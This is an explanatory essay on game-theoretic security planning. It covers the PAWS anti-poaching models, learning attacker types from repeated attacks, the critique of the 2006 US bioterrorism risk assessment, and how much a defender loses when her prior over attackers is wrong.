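Yang and colleagues fitted the weights to data that earlier researchers had collected on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 760 people had each played 25 to 30 games in which they chose a target to attack. For each person, Yang and colleagues found the weights that made that person's choices most probable. The three weights differed a lot between people, and each had a roughly bell-shaped distribution.

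They then scored the model's predictions by the average logarithm of the probability it assigned to the target each person actually chose. A higher (less negative) score is better.

| | Data used for fitting | Data held back for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights for everyone | −1.62 | −1.68 |
| Separate weights for each person | −1.09 | −1.15 |

Using separate weights improved the score on the test data by 0.53, making the observed choices about 1.7 times as probable under the model. If the scores are averages per choice, as their size suggests, the typical probability given to the chosen target rose from about 19 to 32 per cent. The scores were only slightly lower on the test data than on the training data, so the improvement wasn't just from overfitting to each person's choices.

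This is good evidence that people differ, but it overstates how well rangers could predict a stranger, because each person's separate weights came from other choices by that same person. Rangers usually find a snare without its owner, so they would have to average over the whole distribution of weights. The comparison doesn't measure how much that would improve on using a single set. We also don't know whether Ugandan poachers choose like people playing a game on a website, where a bad choice doesn't lead to a fine or a lion attack.

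Yang and colleagues planned to improve the estimates with two kinds of field data. "Identified" data come from captured poachers who confess where they set their snares. "Anonymous" data come from snares that rangers find with nobody nearby. Their proposed method, PAWS-Learn, combines the two because confessions are rare and anonymous snares don't show how individual poachers differ.

In the example with two squares, if 48 per cent of snares are at the waterhole, the rangers can't tell whether there are two very different groups of poachers or everyone has w₁ of about −9.4. They could find out by raising their coverage to 50 per cent, since the first explanation predicts that 43 per cent of snares will be at the waterhole and the second only 12 per cent.

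Confessions can also mislead planners about how many poachers are bold. Under the original patrol, a bold poacher runs into rangers about 27 per cent of the time and a cautious one 12 per cent. About 69 per cent of captured poachers would then be bold, although only half of all poachers are.

### From poachers to places

PAWS later relied less on describing poachers and more on predicting where they would strike. The newer models use features of the land and records of past patrols and what they found to estimate the chance of finding poaching in each part of a park. They don't need a list of attacker types or a prior over them. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching*, Kar, Ford and colleagues worked with the Uganda Wildlife Authority on forecasts from real poaching records. Researchers have tested other models on data from two Ugandan parks, Queen Elizabeth (about 2,500 square kilometres)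 and Murchison Falls (about 5,000).

Ford and Kar report that patrollers in one field test found a poached elephant and more than a dozen snares, including a roll of elephant snares that poachers hadn't yet set. These finds may have saved several animals, but they aren't strong evidence for the predictions, because rangers also find snares on ordinary patrols. A fair test would compare finds on patrols guided by the predictions with finds on ordinary patrols, for the same amount of walking.

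In a test in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia, researchers gave rangers areas to patrol that a model had classed as high, medium or low risk for poaching. The rangers put comparable effort into the low-risk areas and found no poaching activity there. The model evidently distinguished areas with more poaching from those with less, at least in that sanctuary, without information about who the poachers were.

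A map of likely attacks is based on how poachers behaved under the old patrols. If poachers respond to new patrols, the map goes out of date as soon as rangers follow it, and predicting the new attacks requires a model of how poachers choose where to attack. If they hardly respond, rangers can go where the snares are. Field studies haven't settled how much poachers respond. One found less poaching within eight kilometres of patrol posts but didn't check whether more patrolling had caused the reduction, and several others found no clear evidence of deterrence.

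### Snares that nobody finds

Both approaches depend on records that rangers make only where they patrol. Suppose two areas contain 20 snares each, and rangers find 60 per cent of the snares in the first area and 10 per cent in the second, where they spend much less time. They record 12 snares in the first area and 2 in the second. A manager who assumes these counts show how many snares each area contains will send even more patrols to the first area, which will widen the gap in next month's records.

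The bias also distorts estimates of how poachers choose targets. In these records, 86 per cent of the snares come from the heavily patrolled area, so fitting SUQR to them could produce a positive w₁, which would wrongly imply that poachers are attracted to rangers. The original version of PAWS was vulnerable to this error because it assumed that rangers see every sign of poaching.

If the detection rates are known, dividing the number of snares found by the rate corrects for the ones missed. Twelve divided by 0.6 is 20, and so is 2 divided by 0.1. But the rates depend on vegetation, weather and how well the poacher hid the wire, and they are hard to estimate because nobody knows how many snares a patrol missed. The correction is also very unstable where patrols are sparse. If the rangers had found one snare in the second area instead of two, the estimate would have dropped from 20 to 10,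 and if they had found none, to zero.

Later models treat the true number of attacks as unknown and estimate it together with the chance of detection, or they give less weight to a short patrol that found nothing. Some also estimate how uncertain each prediction is, so that managers can send a few patrols to places they know little about. These methods help, but they can't supply data from a square that no ranger has entered. Fare inspectors in Los Angeles had a milder version of the same problem when they shifted towards large stations.

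### Learning types from repeated attacks

Other researchers study how well a defender could learn in principle if she saw every attack. They measure this by regret, the total payoff she loses compared with using the best fixed plan from the start. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Many methods achieve regret proportional to √T, so halving the average loss takes four times as many rounds.

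*Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* covers a defender who starts out knowing neither the attacker types' payoffs nor how likely each type is. In each round, she faces an attacker whose type is drawn from the same fixed distribution. He sees her current plan and chooses his best response without considering later rounds.

If the defender sees only which action the attacker takes, learning can be impractical. The paper proves that for any learning method there is a game, with only a few actions and types, in which regret is at least of the order of 2 to the power of 2L, where L is the number of bits needed to write down a payoff. For 32-bit payoffs this is 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion. The proof uses games in which the good plans lie in a small region that could be in any of a huge number of places. Every plan outside that region produces the same responses,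 so the defender can only keep trying plans until she finds it.

This is a worst case that a real park is unlikely to match. Payoffs also don't need 32 bits of precision when experts can barely rank the targets. But the result rules out a general guarantee for defenders who, as rangers usually do, see where attacks happen but not who carried them out.

The defender does much better if she learns the attacker's type after each round. Her regret then grows roughly in proportion to √T, as long as she has a fixed, small number of actions. The method first estimates how common each type is and sets aside those too rare to study. It then tries different plans to learn how the remaining types respond, discards the clearly inferior plans, and repeats the process with twice the precision.

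The method's first step estimates the probabilities of K attacker types to within ε, with a chance δ of failure, by observing ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²) attackers. With four types and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this is about 250 attackers for a precision of ten percentage points and 25,400 for one point.

Ignoring rare attacker types makes sense when all attacks cause similar damage, because a type that rarely appears can't affect the average much. It is more worrying when the rarest type is a terrorist. The theory measures payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, and when that scale has to include a possible catastrophe, an average error of 0.01 can be larger than all the ordinary losses.

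*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a fixed distribution of attacker types. Several attackers can appear in a round, and each can hit several targets, as a poacher with many snares does. The number of attackers, their types and their capacities can change arbitrarily, but the defender has to know every type's payoffs in advance. The attackers still see her plan and choose their best response for that round.

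If the defender learns after each round who attacked, Chen and colleagues' method keeps her expected regret below 4CF√(K(F+1)T), where C is the largest number of attackers in a round, F is the most targets any one attacker can hit, K is the number of attacker types, and T is the number of rounds. She adds random noise to the counts of past attackers, then plans against the resulting average. Without the noise, an adversary could predict her next plan and send the attackers it handled worst.

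They also prove a bound proportional to √T for a defender who sees only the total number of attacks on each target. The defender may have a vast number of plans, but the payoff of each depends on at most K × F unknown counts, one for each combination of type and capacity. The payoffs of a small set of basis plans therefore determine all the others, and she does not need to work out who carried out which attack. No method can do better than √T in general, even with full information about past attackers.

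This is consistent with the impossibility result, even though the defender sees only the attacks in both cases, because Chen and colleagues assume the defender already knows what each type wants. Experts or earlier data have to supply the list of types and their preferences, and the guarantee doesn't apply if a type is missing.

The bound is also weak over realistic periods. With one attacker per round, four types and up to five targets each, it is about 98√T for the version with full information. The defender's payoff in a round can range from −5 to 5. To guarantee an average loss below 0.5 per round, she would need 38,400 rounds, or 3,200 years if she changes the plan monthly. The method may learn much faster in practice, but Chen and colleagues have tested it only in simulations.

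### An attacker who knows he is being studied

Both results assume that each attacker thinks only about the current round. Albert and colleagues study the opposite case, a single attacker who stays for the whole game and plans ahead. A well-known pricing result gives reason for pessimism here. A shop that sells the same item repeatedly to one patient buyer can't earn more by learning what he is willing to pay than by charging the best fixed price, because he will refuse to buy today if that lowers the price tomorrow.

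Albert and colleagues show that this "No Learning Theorem" is specific to the standard pricing problem and that even a small change to the problem can make it fail. In one of their examples, the buyer values the item at 8, 35 or 96, with equal probability, and the shop can charge only 22, 40 or 61. The shop can also choose among these prices at random, in which case the buyer must accept or refuse before learning the price. The best fixed plan mixes 22 and 61 so that the average price is 35. The buyer accepts unless he values the item at 8, and the shop earns about 23.3 per round. Over two rounds, the shop can earn about 26.2 per round by charging 61 in the first and offering the mixture in the second only if the buyer refuses. A buyer who values the item at 96 doesn't gain by refusing, because he would give up a profit of 35 in the first round to save an average of 26 in the second.

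More generally, they prove that learning helps in a long enough game if some group of types responds to the best fixed plan with actions that no other type uses, and the defender would prefer a different plan against that group. In the proof, the defender waits until the last round to use what she has learned, so an attacker who pretends to be another type does worse for many rounds and benefits in only one. Among randomly generated games with five defender options, this condition held in 40 out of 100 with two types and five attacker actions, and in 98 out of 100 with five types and fifteen attacker actions.

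These percentages are probably too optimistic for real security games, because the simulations drew each type's payoffs independently, so the types usually wanted different things. Terrorists, smugglers and thieves may all prefer a badly guarded entrance, and if they respond to the fixed plan in the same way, the defender can't tell them apart. Albert and colleagues also assume that the defender already knows the possible types, their payoffs and their prior probabilities, and has to learn only which type she is facing.

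### Who sees enough attacks?

Defenders against petty crime are the best candidates for estimating the shares of attacker types from data. In the Blue Line trial, officers with game-theoretic schedules caught about 16 fare evaders every half hour. At that rate they would meet 25,400 evaders in roughly 800 hours of patrol, enough to estimate the shares of four types to within a percentage point. Officers can also often learn an evader's type by asking where he is going. They would still have to correct for the evaders they never meet.

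In *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview*, An and Tambe treat poaching, illegal fishing and illegal logging separately from thefts of phones and laptops. Thieves strike repeatedly, and police have crime records to learn from. Defenders against poaching, illegal fishing and illegal logging can also learn over time, by collecting reports for a month or so, changing the patrols and repeating. But these attackers plan more carefully than pickpockets, and they watch the patrols less thoroughly than Stackelberg theory assumes.

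Poaching records may be enough to predict where poaching will occur but not to identify types of poacher. A park may collect thousands of reports over the years, but most are of snares, with no record of who set them. Such feedback can make learning hopeless if the types' payoffs are unknown. The reports also come from a small part of the park, and both the animals and the poachers move with the seasons.

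Defenders of ports and airports have almost no attack data to learn from. An and Tambe describe these games as ending after a single attack, and say that defenders have traditionally not used machine learning to update their plans because attacks are so rare. The Coast Guard can replace a list of terrorist types with a value of λ, but it still has to ask its experts what that value should be.

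## The US bioterrorism risk assessment of 2006

At Los Angeles airport, experts estimated who might attack, and the software worked out what each type of attacker would do. For its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) instead asked experts to estimate what terrorists would do. A committee of the National Research Council (2008), which advises the US government on science, reviewed the assessment at DHS's request and recommended that nobody use it for decisions until DHS had corrected its flaws.

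A 2004 presidential directive ordered DHS to assess biological threats every two years to help the government decide where to spend its biodefence money. The National Research Council dates the first assessment to January 2006 and DHS's report on it to October.

### A probability for every decision

DHS borrowed its method from studies of nuclear reactor accidents. Analysts draw an event tree, which branches wherever events could go more than one way. Each branch has a probability that may depend on earlier branches, and analysts multiply the probabilities along a path to get the probability of that scenario. If a pump fails 1 per cent of the time and its backup then fails 10 per cent of the time, the chance of losing both is 0.1 per cent.

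The National Research Council's *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* explains how DHS applied this to terrorism. The tree had 17 stages. Some were terrorists' decisions, such as which kind of target to attack and which of 28 biological agents to use, and others were events such as the authorities intercepting the attack. DHS gave every branch a probability, including those for terrorists' decisions. For a single agent, the tree could in theory have 350 million paths and require more than 5,000 different probabilities.

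The experts gave a distribution for each probability. A computer drew 500 sets of probabilities from these distributions and combined each with estimates of how many people would die. The main result was a ranking of the 28 agents by expected deaths.

The committee considered the distributions an unnecessary complication. If an expert thinks a probability is equally likely to be 10 or 30 per cent, the expected number of deaths is the same as if she had said 20 per cent, as long as her errors on different branches are unrelated. In its technical response, DHS (2008) argued that the ranges showed officials how uncertain the ranking was. This is a fair defence, since a plain list from 1 to 28 would have looked far more reliable than it was.

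DHS also divided each agent's risk by the total for all agents, so its report gave only relative risks. DHS says its readers at the White House wanted relative risks. These are enough to compare two agents, but they can't show whether either is dangerous enough to justify the cost of a vaccine. They also hide any error that affects all agents equally. DHS admitted one mistake, in a formula for repeated attacks, and pointed out that it had no effect on the relative risks, although it would have changed the absolute ones by a factor of two.

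### Why the committee objected

Event trees suit storms and reactor failures, which don't adapt to defences as terrorists do. The National Research Council therefore argued that, in a problem this complex, the probability of a terrorist's decision should be "an output of analysis, not an input". It said DHS should estimate what terrorists want and can do, then calculate their decisions from that.

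This is an objection to a prior over actions, which fixes the probability of each attack in advance. A prior over types fixes only the probability of each kind of attacker. The probability of an attack then depends on the defender's plan:

> Probability of action j under plan x = the sum of p(θ) over all types θ whose best response to x is j.

The earlier two-target example shows the difference. Suppose the organised group and the opportunist are equally likely, and the patrol covers target A a quarter of the time. The group attacks A and the opportunist attacks B, so each target gets half the attacks. An analyst who treats these shares as fixed would calculate the expected loss as 0.5 × 9(1−x) + 0.5 × 3x, or 4.5 − 3x, where x is the probability that the patrol covers A.

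| Probability of covering A | Expected loss if attack shares stay fixed | Expected loss if each type reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 3/4 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.00 |

The analyst would station the patrol at A permanently and expect to lose 1.5. But the group would then switch to B, and the actual loss would be 3, which is worse than the 2.25 available at x = 3/4. The same problem arises in other games of this kind, because a prior over actions fixes the attack probabilities. The expected loss is then a linear function of coverage, so by this calculation the defender never gains from randomising.

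### Three ways to calculate terrorists' decisions

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* compares three alternatives that committee members had helped develop. Gregory Parnell, the committee's chair, proposed keeping most of the event tree but assuming that terrorists always choose the branch with the highest expected damage. Events outside their control would still have probabilities. DHS could have made this change fairly quickly with commercial software.

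Gerald Brown and two colleagues proposed an optimisation model. The defender makes investments too large to hide, and the attacker sees them and picks the attack that would do the most damage. The defender then limits the damage with what she has already bought. For example, she can hand out a vaccine only if she has stocked it. The model finds the investments that minimise the greatest expected damage, a form of worst-case planning. It also calculates how the attacker would divide his effort among several attacks, so experts don't have to guess it.

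David Banks and Steven Anderson's method generates many random sets of payoffs, solves a game for each, and counts how often each decision is best. This stops an analyst from overlooking a threat that comes a close second. The method resembles a prior over types, because each set of payoffs could describe a different attacker, but the decision that is best most often doesn't always have the best average result. In the two-target example, if the group has a probability of 0.3, covering A a quarter of the time is best in 70 per cent of the games, but its expected loss is 2.55, compared with 2.25 for covering A three-quarters of the time.

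The committee also recommended red teaming, in which people play the terrorists. This can expose weaknesses that planners have missed, but it isn't a method for dividing a budget.

The first two models assume that the attacker wants to cause as much damage as possible. The committee cited a captured al-Qaeda manual as evidence and added that an attacker with other aims would do less harm. That is true of the worst-case plan, whose loss is an upper limit, but the plan may spend a lot on defending against attacks that no real group wants to carry out.

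Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010), in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, compared risk analysis for chance hazards with risk analysis for intelligent attackers. Their model includes the defender's decisions before an attack, the attacker's decisions during it and the defender's response afterwards. They demonstrated it on a bioterrorism problem with made-up data, so the results can't show which approach better predicts what real terrorists do. The two approaches can rank the same threats differently, as a simpler invented example shows.

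| Threat | Experts' probability | Expected deaths if it occurs | Risk if attacks are chance events | Risk if the attacker chooses the deadliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70% | 100 | 70 | 0 |
| Y | 25% | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| Z | 5% | 600 | 30 | 600 |

Threat Z moves from last place in the chance model to first in the choice model. In the chance model, a complete defence against Z would save 30 lives. In the choice model, the attacker would switch to Y, and the defence would save 400 lives. The choice model is also a poor way to rank threats, because it assigns Y no risk until someone blocks Z.

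### Attackers who know more than the analyst

Gerald Brown and Tony Cox, who both served on the committee, later took the criticism further in response to a 2010 paper by Barry Ezell, Detlof von Winterfeldt and others, including the DHS manager responsible for the assessment. Ezell and his co-authors considered expected consequences a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. They calculated risk as the probability of an attack, times the probability that it succeeds, times the consequences. They also held that all probabilities, for terrorism and natural hazards alike, depend on what the analyst currently knows.

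Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that an attacker's decision depends on what he knows, which may be more than the analyst knows. In their main example, an attacker can choose plan A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, with a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000. The attacker picks whichever plan is more likely to succeed.

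An analyst who knows only these figures would predict plan B and spend the whole budget defending against it. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, in which case he uses it and succeeds. Otherwise he tries A, which works 30 per cent of the time. Defending only against B would then save 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000 lives on average. Defending against both would save 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000, or 576,000.

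Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can research both plans and chooses A if both would work. The expected deaths in all three cases follow from their figures.

| What the attacker can find out | Chance he tries A | Chance he tries B | Expected deaths, defending only against B | Expected deaths, defending against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
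| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Even an analyst who had the attack probabilities right could miscalculate the expected deaths. In the second case, she might multiply the 60 per cent chance of an attack with B by B's 60 per cent chance of success and expect 360,000 deaths from B without any defences. The correct figure is 600,000, because the attacker uses B only when he knows it will work.

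Brown and Cox recommend minimising the largest expected loss across all attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. In this example, that means defending against both plans, which keeps expected deaths to at most 144,000. However, this defence results in an extra 60,000 expected deaths if the attacker can't find out anything useful.

They also claim, misleadingly, that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because he sometimes discovers that neither would work and gives up. Research lowers the chance of an attack from 100 to 72 per cent, but it raises the chance of a successful attack from 60 to 72 per cent.

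Their other examples involve an attacker who learns the analyst's results. If he avoids the attacks ranked most likely, the ranking turns out wrong, and if he copies the top-ranked attack, even a random ranking would come true. The 2006 report was classified, so terrorists probably couldn't have read it, but they could have noticed some of the resulting spending. A Stackelberg plan doesn't have this weakness, because the defender chooses it assuming the attacker will see it.

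### The department's defence

DHS accepted that it should model intelligent attackers better, but it rejected the committee's conclusion that the assessment was unfit for use. Ezell and von Winterfeldt, who had polled specialists and reviewed the literature for DHS, reported that risk analysts disagreed about whether to elicit probabilities for terrorists' decisions. DHS also said that a simpler analysis in the same report had confirmed 75 to 80 per cent of its priorities. This is somewhat reassuring, but DHS doesn't say how much the two analyses relied on the same experts and data.

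According to DHS, its intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' aims and decision-making before giving their probabilities. DHS adds that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, agreed at a meeting that such estimates could take the attacker's intelligence into account. Ezell later made a similar point against Brown and Cox, who replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't allow for information they don't have.

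Brown and Cox are right about hidden information, but experts can anticipate a reaction to a defence they know about. If the patrol were always at A, they would predict that the organised group would strike B. DHS could in principle elicit separate attack probabilities for every possible defence, which would change with the defender's plan as best responses do. This fits Ezell's view that all probabilities are conditional.

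The amount of work is a problem because the experts would have to reconsider the terrorists' decisions for every combination of defences. Ten measures that DHS could either adopt or reject would give 1,024 combinations. A single set of probabilities describes only how terrorists might respond to the defences the experts had in mind, so DHS can't use it to predict how terrorists would respond to a new vaccine stockpile, which it needs to know when deciding whether to buy one.

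DHS's best argument against the alternative models proposed by Parnell and Gerald Brown was that they assume the attacker knows which choices will cause the most damage. DHS pointed out that even the US government couldn't always predict this, despite a decade of work. A realistic model would need data on the consequences that terrorists expect, which DHS didn't have. In the example with threats X, Y and Z, an attacker who wrongly believed that Y was the deadliest would choose it, and all the risk would move to Y.

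For the 2008 edition, DHS added indirect economic losses and damage to agriculture and the environment, revised how it calculated relative risk, and corrected the formula for repeated attacks. It postponed the search for other ways to model terrorists' decisions until the 2009 fiscal year, when it planned several projects on decision analysis. DHS therefore seems to have changed what it counted as harm much more than how it predicted attacks. The committee had already advised against using the version DHS proposed for 2008.

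### Would a prior over types do better?

A prior over types addresses the committee's main objection, because each type can change targets when the defences change. It is also likely to stay accurate for longer, because a new defence can redirect next month's attacks but usually takes longer to change which groups exist and what they want. Exceptions include a defence that persuades one group to give up, or a group that sends a different member after testing the screening system.

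Another of Brown and Cox's examples shows how an analyst can go wrong by ignoring attacker types. They imagine records of attacks by elite and ordinary members of a terrorist organisation.

| | Successes with attack A | Successes with attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

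B works better than A for both types of attacker, but it looks less dangerous in the totals because ordinary members carry out nearly all the B attacks. An analyst who sees only the bottom row would therefore defend against A and hope to push attackers towards B. If everyone switched to B and kept the same success rates, the share of attacks that succeed would rise from 29 to 49 per cent. Brown and Cox don't explain why elite attackers chose A 1,000 times out of 1,011 when B worked so much better. If good opportunities for B are rare, the switch would do less harm than the table suggests. Still, a defender with separate records for each type could avoid the analyst's mistake.

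Types can also represent what an attacker knows, since Harsanyi's definition includes a player's information. In the example with a million lives at stake, one type has learned that B will work and another has learned that it won't, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A Bayesian defender who includes both types will correctly choose to defend against both plans, but she has to know that the attacker can investigate B. If she gives this a probability r, and otherwise expects him to learn nothing, she expects 60,000 + 120,000r deaths from defending only against B and 120,000 + 24,000r from defending against both. She should defend against both if r is above 62.5 per cent. She now has to estimate what the attacker can find out instead of which attack will happen, and she may have no better evidence for that.

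DHS's complaint about missing data also applies to attacker types. A Bayesian model can include an attacker who wrongly thinks Y is the deadliest threat, but someone has to estimate how likely that mistake is. The 2006 tree had 28 agents and eight kinds of target, or 224 combinations, so a model with four types would need 896 attacker payoffs, before considering how defences change them. A formula could reduce that number, as at the airport, but experts would have to supply the formula.

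A prior over types is just as vulnerable to poor judgement. Brown and Cox cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasts to argue that expert probabilities for the actions of countries, combatants and leaders are slightly less useful than random guesses. That research didn't test estimates of attacker types, but there is little reason to expect experts to be much better at those. Brown and Cox also object that experts disagree and that nobody can independently reproduce their estimates. Both objections would apply equally to expert estimates of how likely an elite attacker is.

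Even a real attack might not settle such disagreements. The National Research Council advised DHS to stop modelling repeated attacks, partly because it believed the first attack would change every assumption and number in the assessment.

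## What happens when the prior is wrong

A defender who can't check her prior can still calculate how much she would lose if it were wrong. The example with two targets is small enough to calculate this exactly. One patrol covers target A with probability x and target B otherwise, and p is the probability that the attacker is the organised group rather than the opportunist. The best plan is x = 1/4 when p is below 1/4 and x = 3/4 when p is above it.

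### Three errors in the two-target example

Suppose the defender believes p is 0.2, so she covers A a quarter of the time and expects to lose 1.95 per attack. If half of attackers really come from the group, her average loss is 0.5 × 6.75 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 3.75. Covering A three-quarters of the time would have kept it to 2.25. The opposite mistake adds much less to her loss. If she believes p is 0.5 when it is really 0.2, she loses 2.25 instead of 1.95.

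Picking the wrong one of these two plans lowers the defender's expected payoff by six times the distance between the true p and 1/4. Underestimating the group can therefore lower it by up to 4.5, and overestimating the group by at most 1.5. Even a large error does no harm if her estimate is on the same side of 1/4 as the true p.

The Bayesian plan can also be a poor choice when it gains very little. At p = 0.2, it saves only 0.3 compared with the worst-case plan, x = 3/4. But if every attacker comes from the group, she loses 6.75, which is 4.5 more than under the worst-case plan. The worst-case plan is therefore better on average if there is more than a 6.25 per cent chance that her intelligence is worthless and all the attackers belong to the group.

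This doubt belongs in the prior, as a Bayesian would say. A 6.25 per cent chance that p = 1 and a 93.75 per cent chance that p = 0.2 give an expected p of exactly 1/4. But the defender then has to estimate how likely her own sources are to be badly wrong, and she probably has even less evidence about that than about the attackers.

Leaving out a type can do more damage than either of these errors. Suppose the defender hasn't thought of a saboteur who would cause a loss of 20 at B and nothing at A. Under x = 3/4, B is uncovered three-quarters of the time, so she loses 15 on average if he comes, though she had expected to lose no more than 2.25 to any attacker. If she had listed him, the worst-case plan would have set the group's damage at A, 9(1−x), equal to his damage at B, 20x. This gives x = 9/29, or about 0.31, and limits the loss to about 6.2.

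The Bayesian plan for p = 0.2 would have lost 5 to the saboteur, a third of what the worst-case plan loses. The Bayesian plan does better by luck, since it guards B heavily only because of the opportunists. A worst-case plan may protect the defender against the listed types by moving guards away from the place an unlisted type will attack.

An unlikely saboteur can also change the Bayesian plan. If the other attackers are 30 per cent group members and 70 per cent opportunists, the best plan without him is x = 3/4. Reducing x by 0.01 raises the average loss from those attackers by only 0.006 but reduces the loss from a saboteur by 0.2, so a 3 per cent chance of a saboteur is enough to move the best plan to x = 1/4.

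With just the original two types, the defender only needs to judge whether p is above 1/4 to choose a plan. Above 1/4, the Bayesian and worst-case plans are the same, and the expected loss is 2.25 whatever p is. Below 1/4, the Bayesian plan improves on the worst-case plan, but the size of the improvement depends on p, which she can't check. An error of ten percentage points in p there changes the stated loss by 0.6.

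### Least favourable priors

If the defender uses the best plan for each prior, the expected loss rises with p until p reaches 1/4, then stays at 2.25. Every p from 1/4 to 1 is therefore a least favourable prior, one for which the best plan's expected loss is highest. The worst-case plan is a best plan for all of these priors, so a defender who uses it acts like a Bayesian who believes that at least a quarter of attackers come from the group.

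This connection holds in general when whatever the attacker gains is the defender's loss. Let L(θ, x) be the defender's expected loss when type θ makes his best response to plan x. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for two-player zero-sum games, has a version that covers this case:

Let L(θ, x) be the loss from plan x against attacker type θ. A plan's worst-case loss is the largest L(θ, x) over all types θ. The smallest worst-case loss over all plans equals the largest value, over all priors p, of the smallest expected loss any plan achieves under p.

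The left side is the loss that the worst-case plan guarantees, and the right side is the expected loss under a least favourable prior. The theorem requires each type's loss to be convex in x, meaning that a mixture of two plans never loses more than the average of their losses. This is always true in a zero-sum game, because the attacker picks the largest of several losses that are each linear in x.

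The theorem is useful because it turns a worst-case plan into a claim about attackers that people can judge. With the saboteur on the list, the least favourable prior assigns a probability of 69 per cent to the group, 31 per cent to the saboteur and zero to the opportunist. A police chief who finds it absurd that nearly a third of attackers are saboteurs has good reason to think that x = 9/29 is too cautious.

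When the two sides' interests aren't opposed, the worst-case plan may not be the best plan for any prior. Suppose each of two thieves likes one target that the defender cares about and one that she doesn't.

| Attacker type | His gain at A | His gain at B | Her loss at A | Her loss at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
| Thief 2 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

If she covers A a quarter of the time, thief 1 expects 0.75 from either target and, under the usual rule about ties, goes to A and does no harm. Thief 2 also goes to A, and she loses 8 × 3/4, or 6. If she covers A three-quarters of the time, she loses nothing to thief 2 and 6 to thief 1. If she covers each target half the time, each thief goes to the target where he can harm her, and she loses 4 to either one.

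The worst-case plan is therefore x = 1/2, with a loss of 4. But if thief 1 has probability p, the plan x = 1/4 has an expected loss of 6(1−p) and the plan x = 3/4 has an expected loss of 6p. The smaller of these is never above 3, so a Bayesian would never choose x = 1/2, whatever she believed about the thieves. Secretly tossing a coin between the two better plans doesn't help, because the thieves would observe that A is covered half the time. (Tossing the coin in public would work, because each thief would then respond to the plan it picked, and her expected loss would be 3 against either of them.)

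### Small errors in the attacker's payoffs

The examples so far have had errors only in the list of types or their probabilities. Errors in the payoffs can do as much harm, because a small one can change the choice of an attacker who is nearly indifferent between two actions. In the game used earlier to show the value of commitment, the defender plays a with probability 0.66 and gets 3.66. The attacker expects 0.68 from d and 0.66 from c, so he narrowly prefers d, as she wants. If a successful d is really worth 1.9 to him instead of 2, he expects only 0.646 from it and plays c. Her payoff then falls to 1.66, so a 5 per cent error in one number reduces it by more than half.

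She can guard against this by playing a with probability 0.6. She then gets 3.6, and the attacker will choose d as long as it is worth at least 1.5 to him. Her payoff falls by 0.06, but the error she can tolerate rises from 3 to 25 per cent.

*Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games* (Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus, 2022) explains why near-ties are so common. If the attacker had a clear favourite, the defender could usually do better by moving guards there from targets he finds less attractive, until several targets were equally attractive to him. An optimal plan therefore tends to leave the attacker so close to indifferent that a tiny error changes which target he attacks.

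Mutzari and colleagues study games with several defenders, each protecting different targets against the same attacker. Planning for the worst case isn't well defined in these games, since the attack that is worst for one defender may suit another, so they instead model an attacker whose choice is slightly random. If a target is worth at least δ less to him than another, he attacks it with probability below ε. They prove that the defenders then have plans that stay close to an equilibrium when the payoffs are slightly wrong. Someone still has to choose δ and ε, and Mutzari and colleagues note that the right values depend on the scale of the payoffs and the number of targets.

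### Distributions over payoffs

Experts who are unsure about a payoff can give a range of values with probabilities instead of one number. This amounts to a prior over infinitely many attacker types. Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe, in *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, let each of the attacker's payoffs follow a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve. The defender's problem becomes:

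> Choose coverage x to maximise the sum, over all targets t, of q(t, x) × D(t, x).

Here D(t, x) is the defender's expected payoff from an attack on target t, and q(t, x) is the probability that t is the attacker's best target under the distributions. Nobody knows how to solve this exactly. Their most successful approximation draws thousands of random attackers and starts with no target covered. It then adds coverage in small steps, each time to the target where it helps the defender most, and tracks which attackers switch targets.

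The experiments used random games with five targets and one guard, with 100 games for each level of uncertainty. Each plan was scored against 100,000 simulated attackers. A plan based on the average value of each payoff scored very badly, often worse than covering every target equally. An exact solver limited to seven sampled attackers did somewhat better. Four approximate methods did much better still, and their scores were within 0.05 of each other on almost every game. The greedy method scored highest in more than 90 per cent of the games, and its lead grew in games with up to 100 targets.

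The tests with simulated attackers are strong evidence against planning with single best guesses when the defender knows she is unsure. But the simulated attackers came from the same distributions the solvers used, so the tests don't show how much a defender loses if she gets the distributions wrong.

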